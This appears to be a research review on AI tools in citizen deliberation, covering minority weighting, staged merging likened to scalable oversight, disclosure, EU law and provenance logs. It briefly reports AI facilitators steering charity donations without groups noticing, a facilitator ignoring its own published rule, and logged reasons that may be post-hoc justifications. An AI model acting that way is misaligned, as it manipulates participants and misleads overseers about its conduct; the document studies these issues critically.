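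The developers also found that statements revised after the critiques gave the minority more than its share of the weight, an effect that no participant could have detected. They measured this by converting opinions and statements into numerical representations of their meaning and placing them between "yes" and "no" on the question. The first statements had given the majority and minority roughly the weight that their numbers warranted.

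One possible reason is that people who dislike the first statement have more to say about it, so the revision mainly reflects their critiques. If so, critiquing gives dissenters a lot of influence. Whether their extra weight is a fault depends on what the group wants, and participants did approve of the revised statements more than the first ones. But they worked privately and didn't know how the group was split, so they couldn't have noticed the imbalance and decided whether to accept it.

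In this analysis, "minority" means the smaller side on a yes-or-no question, whereas in the summarising study it meant people with unusual reasons. A statement could be correctly placed between "yes" and "no" and still not mention Rosa's pharmacy.

### Letting people correct their predicted votes

Tessler and colleagues propose letting participants see and correct the predictions during the session. They also suggest that the system ask a person clarifying questions when its prediction of that person's preferences is uncertain. They published these ideas in August 2025 as tools to explore, and the tools have not been tried so far.

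In the street example, Omar might see the order A, B, C on his screen and move B to the top. The system would count again, and B would win. For this to work, Omar has to read the drafts. Three are manageable, but 32 drafts of 100 words each come to 3,200 words, which is too much to read carefully in a 15-minute session.

A practical display would have to be selective. In the example, the system could ask only Marta, Neil and Omar whether they really prefer A to B. The result depends on each of their preferences, so this would catch any single mistake that could change the winner. The participants would have to trust the software to identify the close contests, but they could judge the two statements for themselves.

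Clarifying questions take less effort. Omar could say in one sentence whether an exemption for disabled people matters to him, and his reply could correct his predicted ranking of every draft. But this works only if the system detects when a prediction is uncertain. Because Omar wrote clearly about deliveries, the model might assign high confidence to a wrong prediction, and he would get no question. The same could happen to people whose writing style the model routinely misreads. A display of predictions would give participants a chance to catch such errors, if they take the time to look.

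Showing a prediction could also influence the person it describes. Omar may not have a settled ranking before he reads the statements, and he may simply accept the one the software predicts. Organisers could test for this by asking half the participants to rank the statements before seeing their predictions, and the other half afterwards. If the second half agreed with the predictions much more often, seeing the predictions would be shaping their preferences.

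Some participants might also use corrections to gain an advantage. Quinn could move A to last place to try to help B. This would not work here because three people still rank A first. But no ranked voting method that gives everyone a say can rule out such tactics in every case. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that participants may already misstate their opinions to shift the result, and that some could learn how to do this over repeated sessions. An editable ranking would make it easier, since participants could immediately see how the system had interpreted them and adjust their answers.

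Organisers could also run a simpler check that requires no new display. Once participants have ranked the four statements they see, they could compare those rankings with the system's predictions for the same statements. Organisers could tell each person how well the two matched, and check whether the match was worse for older people or for those writing in a second language. This would show which participants' predicted rankings may be unreliable, but it would not uncover mistaken predictions about the drafts that the system discarded.

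### Merging a thousand opinions in stages

The experiments used groups of up to five people, small enough for a human mediator to read everything. Tessler and colleagues want to make the procedure work for much larger groups. A thousand opinions of 100 words each would be as long as a book, and few participants would read them all. Few could therefore tell whether the final statement was faithful, bland or based on opinions the model had made up.

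Tessler and colleagues compare this to *scalable oversight*, the problem in AI safety of supervising a system whose work is too large or too difficult for people to check directly. They borrow two approaches from that field. One is to have an AI model criticise the output. In a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, such criticism helped people find more flaws in summaries. The other is to divide the task into parts that people can check, as Wu and colleagues did in 2021 to summarise whole books.

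Applied to deliberation, the second approach means merging opinions in stages. A thousand residents join 100 virtual tables of ten, and the system writes a statement for each table. It then merges these into ten cluster statements, each covering ten tables, and merges those into one. This produces 111 statements, but each resident needs to follow only the three for her table, her cluster and the whole group. Tessler and colleagues argue that this is more transparent than merging a thousand opinions at once, because people can inspect the statements at each level. They have not yet tested it, and they call for trials in real settings.

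The plan has an advantage over the book summaries because the people who wrote the opinions are present, and each knows better than any outside checker whether the table's statement reflects what she wrote. If the tables also share their opinions, everyone can read ten of them, about 1,000 words, in a few minutes.

But a merge can look fair at every table and still produce a misleading result. Suppose there are 100 tables of ten people, and one person at each table objects to the street closure because she can't walk far. A statement written for broad agreement may leave out an objection that only one person at the table raised. If this happens at all 100 tables, the objection doesn't reach the second stage, and no later stage can recover it. A system that read all the opinions together could have found that 100 people made the same point.

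Seating alone could change this outcome. If the same 100 people filled ten tables, their objection would dominate those tables' statements. If those tables were in the same cluster, it would probably dominate the cluster statement too and reach the final stage. Organisers usually mix people so that each table hears a range of views, which helps discussion but spreads this group as thinly as possible.

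The objection need not disappear. In groups of up to five, the Habermas Machine gave minorities at least their proportional weight, and it might also give one person in ten a sentence in the table's statement. If all ten statements then mentioned disabled access, the second-stage merge might present a view held by a tenth of the residents as one shared by everyone. The first-stage statements would need to record how many people held each view for the later stages to avoid both losing the objection and overstating its support.

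Participants could detect only part of the problem through inspection. Each of the 100 people could see that her own objection was missing, as Rosa could with her summary, but not that the other 99 people's objections were missing too. Since nobody else at her table shared her objection, she might reasonably accept its omission.

To prevent this, organisers could send forward a list of the points each table left out, with the number of people who raised each one. Tessler and colleagues note that a group statement can record disagreements as well as shared views, so such a list would fit the design. The final stage could then add up objections raised by only one person at a table and return any that were common across tables for discussion. Software would have to recognise that "I can't walk far" and "my husband needs the car to reach the pharmacy" are related, and it could get this wrong.

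As a second check, an AI critic could search all 1,000 original opinions for views missing from the final statement. The critic should probably run on a different model from the one that wrote the statements, although that may not be enough if LLMs tend to give similar answers. To test these checks directly, researchers could plant a known view at every table, merge the statements with and without the checks, and count how often the final statement includes the view and gives the correct number of people who held it.

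## What are participants told about the AI, and how do they react?

Organisers have several separate things to disclose about an AI, including its presence, what it does and the mistakes it tends to make. For example, a participant may know that an AI drafts her group's statements without knowing that it also predicts how she would vote on them. People's reactions depend on how they encounter the AI. In a large German survey, people were less willing to join a deliberation when they read that an AI would do part of the work. In a live chatroom experiment, telling people that a bot was an AI made little measurable difference.

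### Five levels of disclosure

Suppose the organisers of the discussion about the shopping street want to tell residents about their AI system. They could disclose any of the following:

| Level | What residents might read | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | An AI system takes part in this discussion | Decide whether to come |
| Tasks | It writes the summary and invites quiet people to speak | Know which parts of the process to check |
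| Model and instructions | The model's name, and the rule that drops themes raised by fewer than three people | Question the rule, or ask someone with technical knowledge to do so |
| Interventions | A log of when the system spoke, and to whom | Look for patterns, such as who never got an invitation |
| Known errors | In tests, the system often left out objections that only one person raised | Look for that error in the summary |

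Disclosure at one level doesn't guarantee disclosure at the others, and the levels matter at different times. People need to know before they sign up that an AI will be present and what it will do, because either can affect whether they accept the invitation. A log of the AI's interventions can only build up as the discussion goes on.

A drawback of fully disclosing the instructions is that participants may adapt to them. If Rosa learns that the software keeps any theme that three people raise, she can ask two neighbours to mention the pharmacy. It's hard to see the harm in her case, but an organised group could do the same to fill a summary with its own themes.

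### What a filled-in disclosure document looks like

In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) propose a template called the *democratic system card*, based on the model cards and system cards that AI developers publish about their products. Users of the template describe a decision-making process, assess it on thirteen dimensions using guiding questions, and then judge how much power it should have.

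Six of the dimensions concern the quality of the process, such as whether the participants are representative and well informed. Three concern the commissioning authority, including whether it has committed to the result. The other four concern the public, including whether people know the process exists and whether outside watchdogs monitor it.

The power scale runs from level 0, where the authority decides alone, to level 5, where democratic bodies also decide when and how to use such processes. At level 1, participants only advise. At level 2, the authority must carry out their decision unless it uses a veto procedure fixed in advance, and from level 3 up, the decision is binding. Residents would probably want to know the level before anything about the software, because it determines what will happen to the statement they are working on.

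Ovadya and colleagues include a partly completed example card for the Habermas Machine. Its first entry mentions the predicted rankings, so a participant who read it would learn about the hidden election.

The dimension closest to transparency is *legibility*. It asks how far people can access, understand and verify information about four things: the process, the way it was carried out, the decisions, and the reasons and inputs behind them. For a session with five residents like the one described earlier, honest answers would run roughly like this:

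| What the card asks about | An honest answer |
|---|---|
| The process | Anyone can look up how it works, but few residents would follow the voting method without help |
| How it was carried out | Residents see the displayed statements and their own rankings. They can't see the discarded drafts or the predicted rankings, so they can't check the count |
| The decision | Everyone can read the winning statement |
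| Reasons and inputs | Each resident knows her own opinion and critique, but not what the others wrote |

The second answer is the most useful because it identifies a gap the organisers could fix. A short notice saying "we use AI to help you find common ground" would have hidden that gap.

The card has weaknesses as a document for participants. Ovadya and colleagues wrote it mainly for decision-makers and campaigners who are comparing processes, and its thirteen dimensions are a lot to read before an evening's discussion. They also offer an online template that an LLM can fill in as a first draft. This saves work, but someone who knows how the session ran has to check the draft, or residents will be reading an LLM's guesses about the AI used in their session. The card is a proposal, and it would be easy to test whether people who read a one-page version can afterwards say what the system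 did.

### What participation platforms report

Less is known about what real platforms tell their users. In *AI in Deliberative Democracy*, Östling, Valtenbergs and Skolmeistere started from a list of 27 online platforms that host citizen deliberation and have public bodies among their clients. They studied the platforms' websites, then sent the operators a short survey with a question on whether and how they kept their AI tools transparent and open to audit. Twelve operators replied.

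The researchers had assumed that all twelve platforms on the list used AI, but only six said they did. If specialists who had read the websites could get this wrong, an ordinary user would probably struggle to tell from the same pages whether an AI was involved. Suspecting AI where there is none is less harmful than missing it, but the mistake still suggests that public information fails at the first level of disclosure.

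Four of the six platforms used AI to produce reports automatically, three to analyse text and three to translate. Some also used it to recommend content, moderate automatically or measure the quality of the deliberation in real time. Participants have an obvious interest in knowing whether they are being scored during a discussion.

Some operators described their technology in detail. Democracy Developers, for example, explained that its platform uses GloVe, a published set of numerical representations of words, to match users' questions to similar ones. Östling and colleagues suggest that open-source code could provide part of the transparency a platform needs, since outsiders can inspect it. Open-source code helps experts and journalists more than it helps residents with little time.

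Four platform operators responded to the statement that AI made deliberation on their platform more inclusive. Three agreed strongly, although one of these was still planning its inclusion measures, and one tended to disagree. None supplied evidence. The survey can't show what participants noticed or understood, because it drew so few replies and all of them came from the organisations that run the platforms. In a conference abstract on the same research, Valtenbergs and Östling warn that users may lose trust, and some of their agency, if an AI clusters opinions or summarises conversations in ways they can't follow.

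### Reactions to a description

The best evidence on how people react before taking part comes from *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025), which surveyed 1,850 adults chosen to reflect the German population in February 2025. Each person read short descriptions of six tasks in an online deliberation, drawn at random from twelve that included summarising contributions, checking facts and selecting participants. Three descriptions said AI tools did the task, and three said human moderators or translators did. After each one, people rated how interested they would be in taking part and how good they expected the deliberation to be.

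When a human did the task, 47.4 percent of respondents rated their willingness to take part above the midpoint of a seven-point scale, compared with 40.0 percent when an AI did it. Willingness was 0.30 points lower for AI on that scale. The share who expected good quality also fell, from 56.9 to 47.5 percent. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this the "AI penalty". The shift in attitudes is modest, but someone recruiting participants would lose about one willing person in six.

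People were especially reluctant to have AI summarise, structure arguments and combine opinions, which are the tasks researchers most want to give it. They rated AI and humans about equally for fact-checking, which is odd because LLMs are known for stating falsehoods confidently. People may think of fact-checking as looking things up and summarising as deciding what somebody meant.

People's education and income did not predict their willingness to take part. How strongly they penalised AI depended on their views of AI, but not on their attitudes to technology in general. Each extra point of concern about AI's risks widened the gap in willingness by 0.13 points. For an otherwise typical person, the gap nearly disappears (0.04 points) if they are two points less concerned than average, and almost doubles (0.56) if they are two points more concerned. People who saw more benefits in AI, or who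 could imagine an AI with a personality or a sense of humour, also penalised it less.

This could affect who takes part. If organisers invited 1,000 people and the survey's percentages held, about 474 would be willing to join a human-run deliberation and about 400 an AI-assisted one. Those who stayed away would tend to be the people most worried about AI, and an assembly without them would be poorly suited to discussing AI policy, for example. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch describe this as a new "deliberative divide", separate from the familiar gaps in participation.

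Of the 761 people who had shown no interest in at least one AI-run format, 45 percent gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason, and 13 percent said they preferred dealing with humans. An LLM sorted these answers into categories. Better disclosure might address the distrust and fear, but it can do little about a preference for humans.

The effect may be smaller in practice. Everyone in the survey saw both AI and human versions, which may have made the AI stand out more than it would in a real invitation. The survey also measured interest rather than actual attendance, which may follow a different pattern. Respondents were also told nothing about safeguards. Someone who reads that AI "can summarise contributions" may assume that the AI has the final say, and might answer differently if a person checked the summary. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call for tests of whether greater transparency, an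 opt-in or outside audits would shrink the penalty.

### Reactions in the room

In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Zurich researchers Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) tested disclosure in live group discussions. People in the UK chatted by text for ten minutes, in groups of four or five, about whether healthcare should use AI. In most groups, a bot called Alex compared the conversation with a list of arguments collected from 66 experts. After two, five and eight minutes, it posted an argument that nobody had mentioned, always starting with "Have you considered".

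The bot was never labelled as AI in the first experiment (1,786 people), but it was in two of the five conditions in the second (2,611 people). The last two columns below show the difference from groups without a bot, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks results unlikely to be due to chance.

| How the bot appeared | Distinct arguments per group | Arguments per person | Feeling represented |
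|---|---|---|---|
| No bot | 15.4 | – | – |
| Alex | 16.2 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Alex (AI Participant) | 16.4 | +0.06 | −0.15* |
| Alex (Moderator) | 17.4 | +0.23* | −0.19* |
| Alex (AI Moderator) | 16.6 | +0.15* | −0.19* |

A bot that openly appeared as an AI moderator still widened the range of arguments people used, and its effect did not differ significantly from that of the same bot without the AI label. The two versions that appeared as ordinary participants also did not differ significantly from each other.

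This result is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the label is harmless. The estimated loss from calling the moderator an AI was 0.08 standard deviations, about a third of the unlabelled moderator's effect, and the experiment could not distinguish a loss of that size from no loss. Some participants may also have guessed from the wording of its messages that the unlabelled Alex was a bot. If many did, the two groups knew nearly the same thing, and the comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of disclosure than it seems.

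In the second experiment, people in groups with a moderator bot felt less well represented, whether or not the bot was labelled as AI. People in all four bot conditions also felt that members had less equal opportunity to contribute, although the balance of comments didn't change. Vuk and colleagues suggest that the bot's arguments may have seemed like intrusions, since it chose them at random, regardless of the flow of the conversation. The list it chose from also contained only expert and mainstream arguments.

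The label "AI Moderator" disclosed that the bot was an AI and hinted at its task, but not that it worked from a fixed list or spoke on a timetable. Those facts would have helped a participant judge why her own view never came up. The experiment therefore tests only minimal disclosure, and fuller disclosure could have produced a stronger reaction in either direction.

Vuk and colleagues contrast their result with the AI penalty found in Germany, but the two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. The German survey asked whether people would join, while everyone in the Zurich experiments had already joined, for pay. The survey also compared AI with human moderators, whereas the Zurich team compared a labelled bot with an unlabelled one. It is quite possible that disclosure deters some people from joining but barely affects those who do join. An experiment could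 test both by sending real invitations, half of which mention the AI, and then following the people who accept.

### When people know only half of it

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* shows what can happen when everyone knows an AI is present but only one person knows what it is doing. The experiment involved 96 people in South Korea, in 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", roles they played for the study. The instructions steered the seniors towards a cautious choice and the junior towards a bold one, and the seniors decided whether the junior deserved a bonus.

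Every group completed one task without AI and one with it. In half the groups, an AI agent posted its own counterarguments at regular intervals. In the other half, the junior member could also send the agent private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. Everyone could see that these posts came from an AI, but only the junior member knew that some of them expressed her views. The designers hoped this would make it safer to disagree.

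It had the opposite effect. On a seven-point scale, juniors rated how safe they felt speaking up at an average of 4.25 without AI, 4.08 when the agent only made its own arguments, and 3.17 when it also relayed theirs. They felt more marginalised when the agent relayed their messages, and rated the AI as less fair than juniors in the other groups did (4.0 against 5.6). In interviews, some said they had expected their opinion to carry more weight coming from the AI, and felt intimidated when it didn't. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

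In a later workshop paper, *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee and Lee (2026) state without qualification that the majority discounted the messages because they seemed non-human. The evidence for this is weaker than their wording suggests. It comes from interviews, and no group received the same messages under a human name. The seniors had instructions to prefer the cautious option and might have dismissed a human objector too, since about 80 percent of all decisions went their way regardless of condition. The agent also spoke only once every eight turns, so the junior's point could arrive after the discussion had moved on. Only 12 juniors used the relay. The drop in their sense of safety was large enough to take seriously, but its cause remains uncertain.

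Still, the seniors' remarks point to a problem with partial disclosure. The seniors gave less weight to messages they believed a machine had thought of, and for some messages that belief was false. The label correctly identified the agent as the poster but misled them about whose view the message expressed. If the organisers had announced that the agent might be passing on a member's opinion, the seniors would have had a reason to listen, but with only one junior in a group of four, they would also have known whose opinion it was.

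Transparency and anonymity can conflict, and the hardest case is a small group with a single dissenter. In an assembly of a hundred people, organisers could label a post "from a participant, reworded by AI" without revealing who wrote it. The same label could identify the dissenter in a group of four, so organisers may have to choose between transparency and anonymity. The dissenter should at least know what the others have been told.

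### Do warnings about errors make people careful?

Many AI products carry a standard warning that their output may be wrong. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, argues that such disclaimers can make people overconfident, because they read the warning as a sign of honesty. In the study, 52 people gave 378 sets of ratings for short informational texts about finance, medicine and AI. Some texts had no disclaimer, and others had one in small print, in bold or in a banner at the top. The participants did not deliberate, so the study bears only indirectly on AI facilitators.

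Trust was high throughout, averaging 3.9 out of 5. People reported slightly more influence from a bold disclaimer (3.4 out of 5) than from the other kinds, but the placement of the disclaimer had no statistically significant effect. However, people who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.1, so the scale probably measured something else, such as a general wish to appear careful.

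The claim about overconfidence rests on open-ended remarks, including one from a person who said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. Supporting the claim would require comparing trust with and without a disclaimer, and Todkar doesn't report that comparison. The disclaimer on the AI texts also didn't say that an AI had written them. The study, which Todkar calls exploratory, is best read as offering a plausible hypothesis.

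The hypothesis is worth testing in deliberation, because a general warning such as "This summary may contain errors" doesn't help participants decide what to check. If the warning were "This system tends to leave out objections that only one person raised, so please check that yours is here", Rosa would know to look for her own objection. Researchers could deliberately leave a point out of a summary, show each version of the warning to half the participants, and count how many people in each group notice the omission.

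### Why lower trust is no reason to conceal the AI

The AI penalty might give organisers a reason not to tell residents that AI is involved. Residents would be more willing to come and would expect a better discussion, and nobody seems to lose if the AI works well.

If organisers concealed the use of AI, they would bring in people who would have stayed away had they known, 74 of the 1,000 invited in the example above. These people would be giving their time and political opinions to a system they had reason to refuse, and the group's statement would be presented as having their support. The assembly would look more representative only because the organisers had deceived them.

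Lower trust may also be justified. AI summaries slightly underrepresent unusual opinions, and AI facilitators have shifted money between charities without the groups noticing. It is therefore sensible to read a summary more carefully after learning that an AI wrote it. Trust should depend on how well the system performs, and people can't adjust their trust in a system they don't know about.

Concealment is also a bad choice for the organiser. In the Zurich experiment, hiding the bot's nature brought no clear benefit once people were in the discussion. If residents later find out, opponents of the decision will have a good argument for rejecting all of it, including the parts AI had no part in.

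People who are worried about AI may stay at home if they are told it will be used. Organisers can respond openly by offering tables with a human facilitator, or by explaining in the invitation who checks the AI's work. Neither approach depends on keeping participants uninformed, though whether explanations and control raise trust is a separate empirical question.

### What European law requires

In the European Union, concealment can also be illegal. Article 50 of the AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people are told they are dealing with an AI. Providers are the organisations that develop the systems or put them on the market. The main exception is when the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The information must be clear and given no later than the first interaction.

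Under the Act, the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI applies from 2 August 2026. A package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duty to tell people about the AI is in a different part of the Act, so organisers should treat it as already binding.

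This duty clearly covers a chatbot that moderates a discussion, but probably not software that summarises the transcript afterwards, because that software never interacts with the participants. A separate rule in Article 50 covers AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Whoever uses the AI must disclose that it generated the text, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The council could therefore publish Rosa's summary without mentioning the AI if a staff member checked it and the council took editorial responsibility for it.

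Even where the Article 50 duty applies, it covers only the first of the five levels. An organiser can comply by labelling a bot as AI, without telling participants which instructions it follows or whom it has prompted to speak. The timing also suits deliberation poorly, because the Act allows the notice to come as late as the first interaction, when a resident may already have taken the evening off work and travelled to the meeting.

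Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation, but few participants could use it. It applies when an organisation relies on certain high-risk systems to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The high-risk list includes systems intended to influence elections, referendums or how people vote in them. A tool that helps an assembly write advice for a council would not normally be on the list, but one that steered discussions just before a referendum might be, depending on what its makers intended.

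The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to contest some automated decisions and have a human review them. This right, too, covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and generally only those made without meaningful human involvement. A group statement that participants vote on and a council then considers is unlikely to qualify. The GDPR's right of access may be more useful. A predicted ranking stored under Omar's name is probably his personal data, so he could ask to see it, but the organiser would normally have a month to reply, and the session would be long over by then. Participants depend on rules the organisers choose to set for any correction that arrives in time to change the group's statement.

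## How can a summary or an intervention be traced to what people said?

*Provenance* is a record that links each part of an AI-written text to the contributions it came from. The simplest form shows quotations beside each theme, as some working tools already do. More demanding methods score how closely each clause resembles each contribution, or regenerate the text without a contribution to see what changes. A live AI facilitator's interventions need a separate log of when it spoke or stayed silent, and why.

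### Quotations beside themes

Suppose the summary of the street discussion includes the sentence "Some residents were worried about access". Rosa might assume this refers to her pharmacy. If the sentence links to its sources, she can open them and see that it is based on three remarks other residents made about delivery vans.

Citations link a summary back to the discussion, so a contribution that the system left out has no link. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what AI agents do, treats omission as one of five things to check separately. The other four are whether a claim has a citation and whether the cited source is relevant, supports the claim, or contradicts it. A summary could have a citation after every sentence and still misreport what the sources say.

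*TRACER* (2026), a system for AI agents that answer questions using software tools, labels each link between a claim and its source as a quotation, a compression or an inference. In a deliberation, these labels would show readers what to check first. An "inference" label, or the lack of any source, could have alerted participants to the idea the Habermas Machine added in the session on compulsory voting.

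Links back to participants' statements matter more when a tool rewrites more of what people said. Participants in Polis, an online platform, vote on short statements that other participants wrote, and the results show those statements in their original words. Talk to the City uses an LLM to extract claims from longer texts and lists quotations under them. Jigsaw's tools do more of the interpreting. According to Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation*, they identify topics, sort statements into them, and summarise the statements and votes. A how-to guide from Jigsaw describes the result as a report on topics, themes and areas of alignment, and mentions its use in a large public conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. Sorting lets a reader find the statements the model had to work with on each topic, but it doesn't show which of them shaped a particular sentence in the summary.

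BCause, a deliberation platform, also handles meeting transcripts. According to *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (2026), its dashboard arranges a discussion into key positions, each with supporting claims and the part of the transcript they came from. Readers can open the transcript with the passages the AI identified as claims or premises highlighted in colour, so they can check whether it mistook a joke or a question for an argument.

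Garetto's *From Knowledge Graphs to Civic Sensemaking* presents Il Corollario, an interactive map of BCause discussions. The map shows people's positions and arguments alongside AI-generated keywords and clusters, and a button leads from a point on the map to the original contribution. A separate panel explains how the contributions were turned into the map. A suggested view called "lone voices" would be a natural place for Rosa to look. Garetto tested the map with users and asked experts to assess it against a list of requirements. The results suggest that it can make a debate easier to navigate, but some risk of misreading remained, and the map needed clearer cues for checking the AI's work.

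### Scoring every clause

Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes a more detailed system, which would trace every clause of a group statement in five stages:

1. Split the statement into clauses of 10 to 25 tokens, which are words or parts of words.
2. Score how similar each clause is to each contribution, using a language model that reads the two together.
3. Remove likely sources and regenerate the clause, to see whether they influenced it.
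4. Record any places where participants referred to one another directly.
5. Rate the confidence of each link by how well the similarity scores and the regenerated clauses agree, using human judgements to calibrate the ratings.

Participants could then ask why a clause appears, and might learn that contributions 47 and 92 probably influenced it, with a confidence of 0.78, give or take 0.09. They could also ask what their own contribution influenced. Rosa needs this second question, because she would see straight away from an empty answer that her objection was missing.

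Zaghouani has not implemented the system, so nobody yet knows how accurate the links would be. The thresholds in the paper are design choices, and the running costs are estimates.

The design also includes a *coverage score* for the statement as a whole. Software groups contributions into themes. For each theme, it scores the closest match between any clause in the statement and any contribution in the theme, with higher scores for closer matches. Coverage is the weighted average of these scores. Organisers can weight all themes equally or by size.

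Suppose one neighbour had made the same point as Rosa, and the software sorted the forty residents' remarks like this:

| Theme | Residents | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| Safety for children | 26 | 0.86 |
| Deliveries | 12 | 0.78 |
| People who can't walk far | 2 | 0.55 |

The coverage score is 0.73 with equal weights and 0.82 when weighted by size. Both scores look acceptable, although the statement barely mentions the third theme. Zaghouani therefore recommends a warning for any theme whose closest match is below 0.7, as the third theme's is.

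The 0.7 threshold is provisional. Zaghouani bases it on the scores that such software typically produces and says organisers should first compare it with people's own judgements of whether a statement represents them. A different similarity model might need a different threshold.

Even a well-chosen threshold would miss some omissions. If Rosa had been the only person to raise her objection, the software might have grouped it with the deliveries under a theme called "access". The sentence about delivery vans would then give the whole theme a score of 0.78, and the software would give no warning. Zaghouani's separate *erasure score* compares the statement with individual critiques that people have marked as important, so it could help only if someone had marked Rosa's objection.

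A similarity model may also score opposite statements as a close match, such as "Residents support closing the street" and "Residents oppose closing the street," which differ by one word. A coverage score therefore works best as a cue for a person to compare the clause with its source.

### Removing a contribution to see what changes

A clause can resemble a contribution without coming from it. An LLM might suggest set hours for deliveries because many towns have them, whether or not any resident mentioned the idea. The third stage of Zaghouani's design is meant to distinguish influence from resemblance with a *knockout test*. The system regenerates the text without one contribution, and if the clause disappears, that contribution probably influenced it.

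If a clause disappears when the text is regenerated without a contribution, that is only weak evidence that the clause came from it, because an LLM can word things differently each time it runs. Removing irrelevant material can also change the output. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) reports that, in experiments on questions about long documents, hiding random areas changed between 3.7 and 10.1 percent of answers. Organisers would need to regenerate the text several times with nothing removed, then check whether the clause disappears more often when the contribution is missing.

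Repetition doesn't solve a second problem, which arises when people agree. Suppose Dana and Eli both ask for cheaper bus fares, and the group statement says that fares should be lower:

| Requests the system reads | Does the clause appear? |
|---|---|
| Dana's and Eli's | Yes |
| Dana's only | Yes |
| Eli's only | Yes |
| Neither | No |

Dana and Eli both asked for the clause, and it would not exist if neither had. But removing only one of their requests leaves the clause in place, so neither of them gets credit under the test.

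Measuring influence by removing one item at a time generally undervalues items that overlap with others. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves this for a simplified model of training data, in which an item gets a value of zero if another item covers the same material. In a deliberation, each person behind a widely shared view would perversely appear to have had no influence, while someone whose unusual remark made it into the statement would appear to have had a lot.

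The remedy is to remove contributions in groups. The standard way to turn the results into individual credit is the *Shapley value*, which averages the difference a contribution makes when the system adds it to every possible set of the others. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) gives the formula for the share of contribution *i* among *n*:

φᵢ = Σ over all sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

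Here v(S) is 1 if the clause appears when the system reads only the contributions in S, and 0 otherwise. Dana's request can be added to two sets, each with a weight of one half. Adding it to the empty set makes the clause appear, a difference of 1. Adding it to the set with Eli's request makes no difference, because the clause already appears. Her share is therefore one half, and so is Eli's.

These shares need careful presentation. If twenty people had asked for cheaper fares, each would get 5 percent, which could make a popular idea look minor. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) points out the opposite problem in a comparison of AI models, where a share of one half hides that the system could have done without either one of the two contributors. A sentence would be more useful to Dana than a number: "Two people asked for this, and either request would have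 been enough."

Exact group testing requires removing every possible set of contributions, and the number of sets grows very fast. Forty contributions form 780 pairs and about 1.1 trillion sets in total. Sampling makes the task manageable. *One Fact, Many Places* used ContextCite, which removes random sets of passages and estimates how much each passage matters. After 128 random removals, the copies of a repeated fact shared roughly the credit that a single source would have received. One answer still took 128 runs, and a large consultation might need more.

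Removing a whole theme at a time would take less computation. The software has already grouped the contributions by theme, so a discussion with five themes would need five new drafts, plus repeats to allow for chance. This would credit Dana and Eli together if the software had put their contributions in the same theme.

Zaghouani estimates that knockout tests would add 50 to 60 percent to the cost of tracing by similarity alone. They would take 15 minutes with 500 participants, two hours with 5,000 and 18 hours with 50,000. The paper doesn't specify whether the system would remove sources one at a time or together, so testing groups of sources thoroughly could cost more. Even a 15-minute test would suit a break between sessions better than a live discussion.

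### A log of what a live facilitator did

A knockout test regenerates a text without a particular comment to see whether the text changes. When a facilitator doesn't call on a participant, there is no text to regenerate, so the only possible evidence is a record of the decision.

*Learning to GUIDE the Group* describes an LLM facilitator that follows 53 written rules in chats between three people. An LLM also wrote the rules and revised them repeatedly, using transcripts of real discussions, participants' feedback and another LLM's comparisons of successive versions. Anyone with access to the list can read the rules. One requires the facilitator to invite silent members to assess the details of a proposal. Another forbids it from suggesting example figures, because they could anchor the group's decision, as may have happened in the charity experiment.

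The system prompts the LLM each time a participant posts a message. The LLM returns its reason for speaking or staying silent, its decision, its reason for the wording, the message and the numbers of the rules it relied on. The platform stores all of this even when the LLM stays silent, but participants see only the message.

If Rosa's discussion had used such a system, one entry might have read:

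| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Rosa has written nothing for four minutes, and the others are discussing delivery hours |
| Decision | Stay silent |
| Reason | The conversation is moving quickly |
| Rule | Delay invitations to quiet members during a fast exchange |
| Message | None |

This entry would show Rosa whether the facilitator applied the rule about inviting silent members or its exception for fast exchanges, which she couldn't learn from the rule list alone. Other rules can conflict, so a participant who has read them still can't predict what the facilitator will do. For example, one rule advises against probing for disagreement when a group agrees quickly and enthusiastically, while another recommends challenging agreement that comes without reasons.

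The facilitator may also fail to follow a published rule. Rule res-00003 requires it to check that an agreement satisfies the conditions of the task and to correct errors at once. In one task, participants negotiated how to divide up to $10. With the learned rules, 12 of the 138 groups that reached a deal agreed on shares that added up to less than the total, compared with 3 of 130 in an earlier study with hand-written instructions. The researchers say that the facilitator rarely followed this rule. The increase could be due to chance, since it isn't statistically significant once they correct for the number of outcomes they tested.

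### Is the stated reason the real one?

The same LLM makes GUIDE's decisions and writes the reasons in its log, so Tsirmpas and colleagues' warning about LLMs' explanations applies to those reasons too.

GUIDE's form lists the reason for the timing before the decision and the rule numbers after the message. If the model fills in the form from top to bottom, the reason can affect the decision, but the model cites the rules only after writing the message, so the citations may be a justification after the fact.

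In GUIDE's training, the LLM that judged the facilitator had instructions to check each stated reason against the transcript and the clock, and to give no credit for how well it was argued. This check can expose a false description, such as "the conversation is moving quickly" when nobody has written for a minute. But a reason can describe the conversation accurately without being the reason the facilitator stayed silent.

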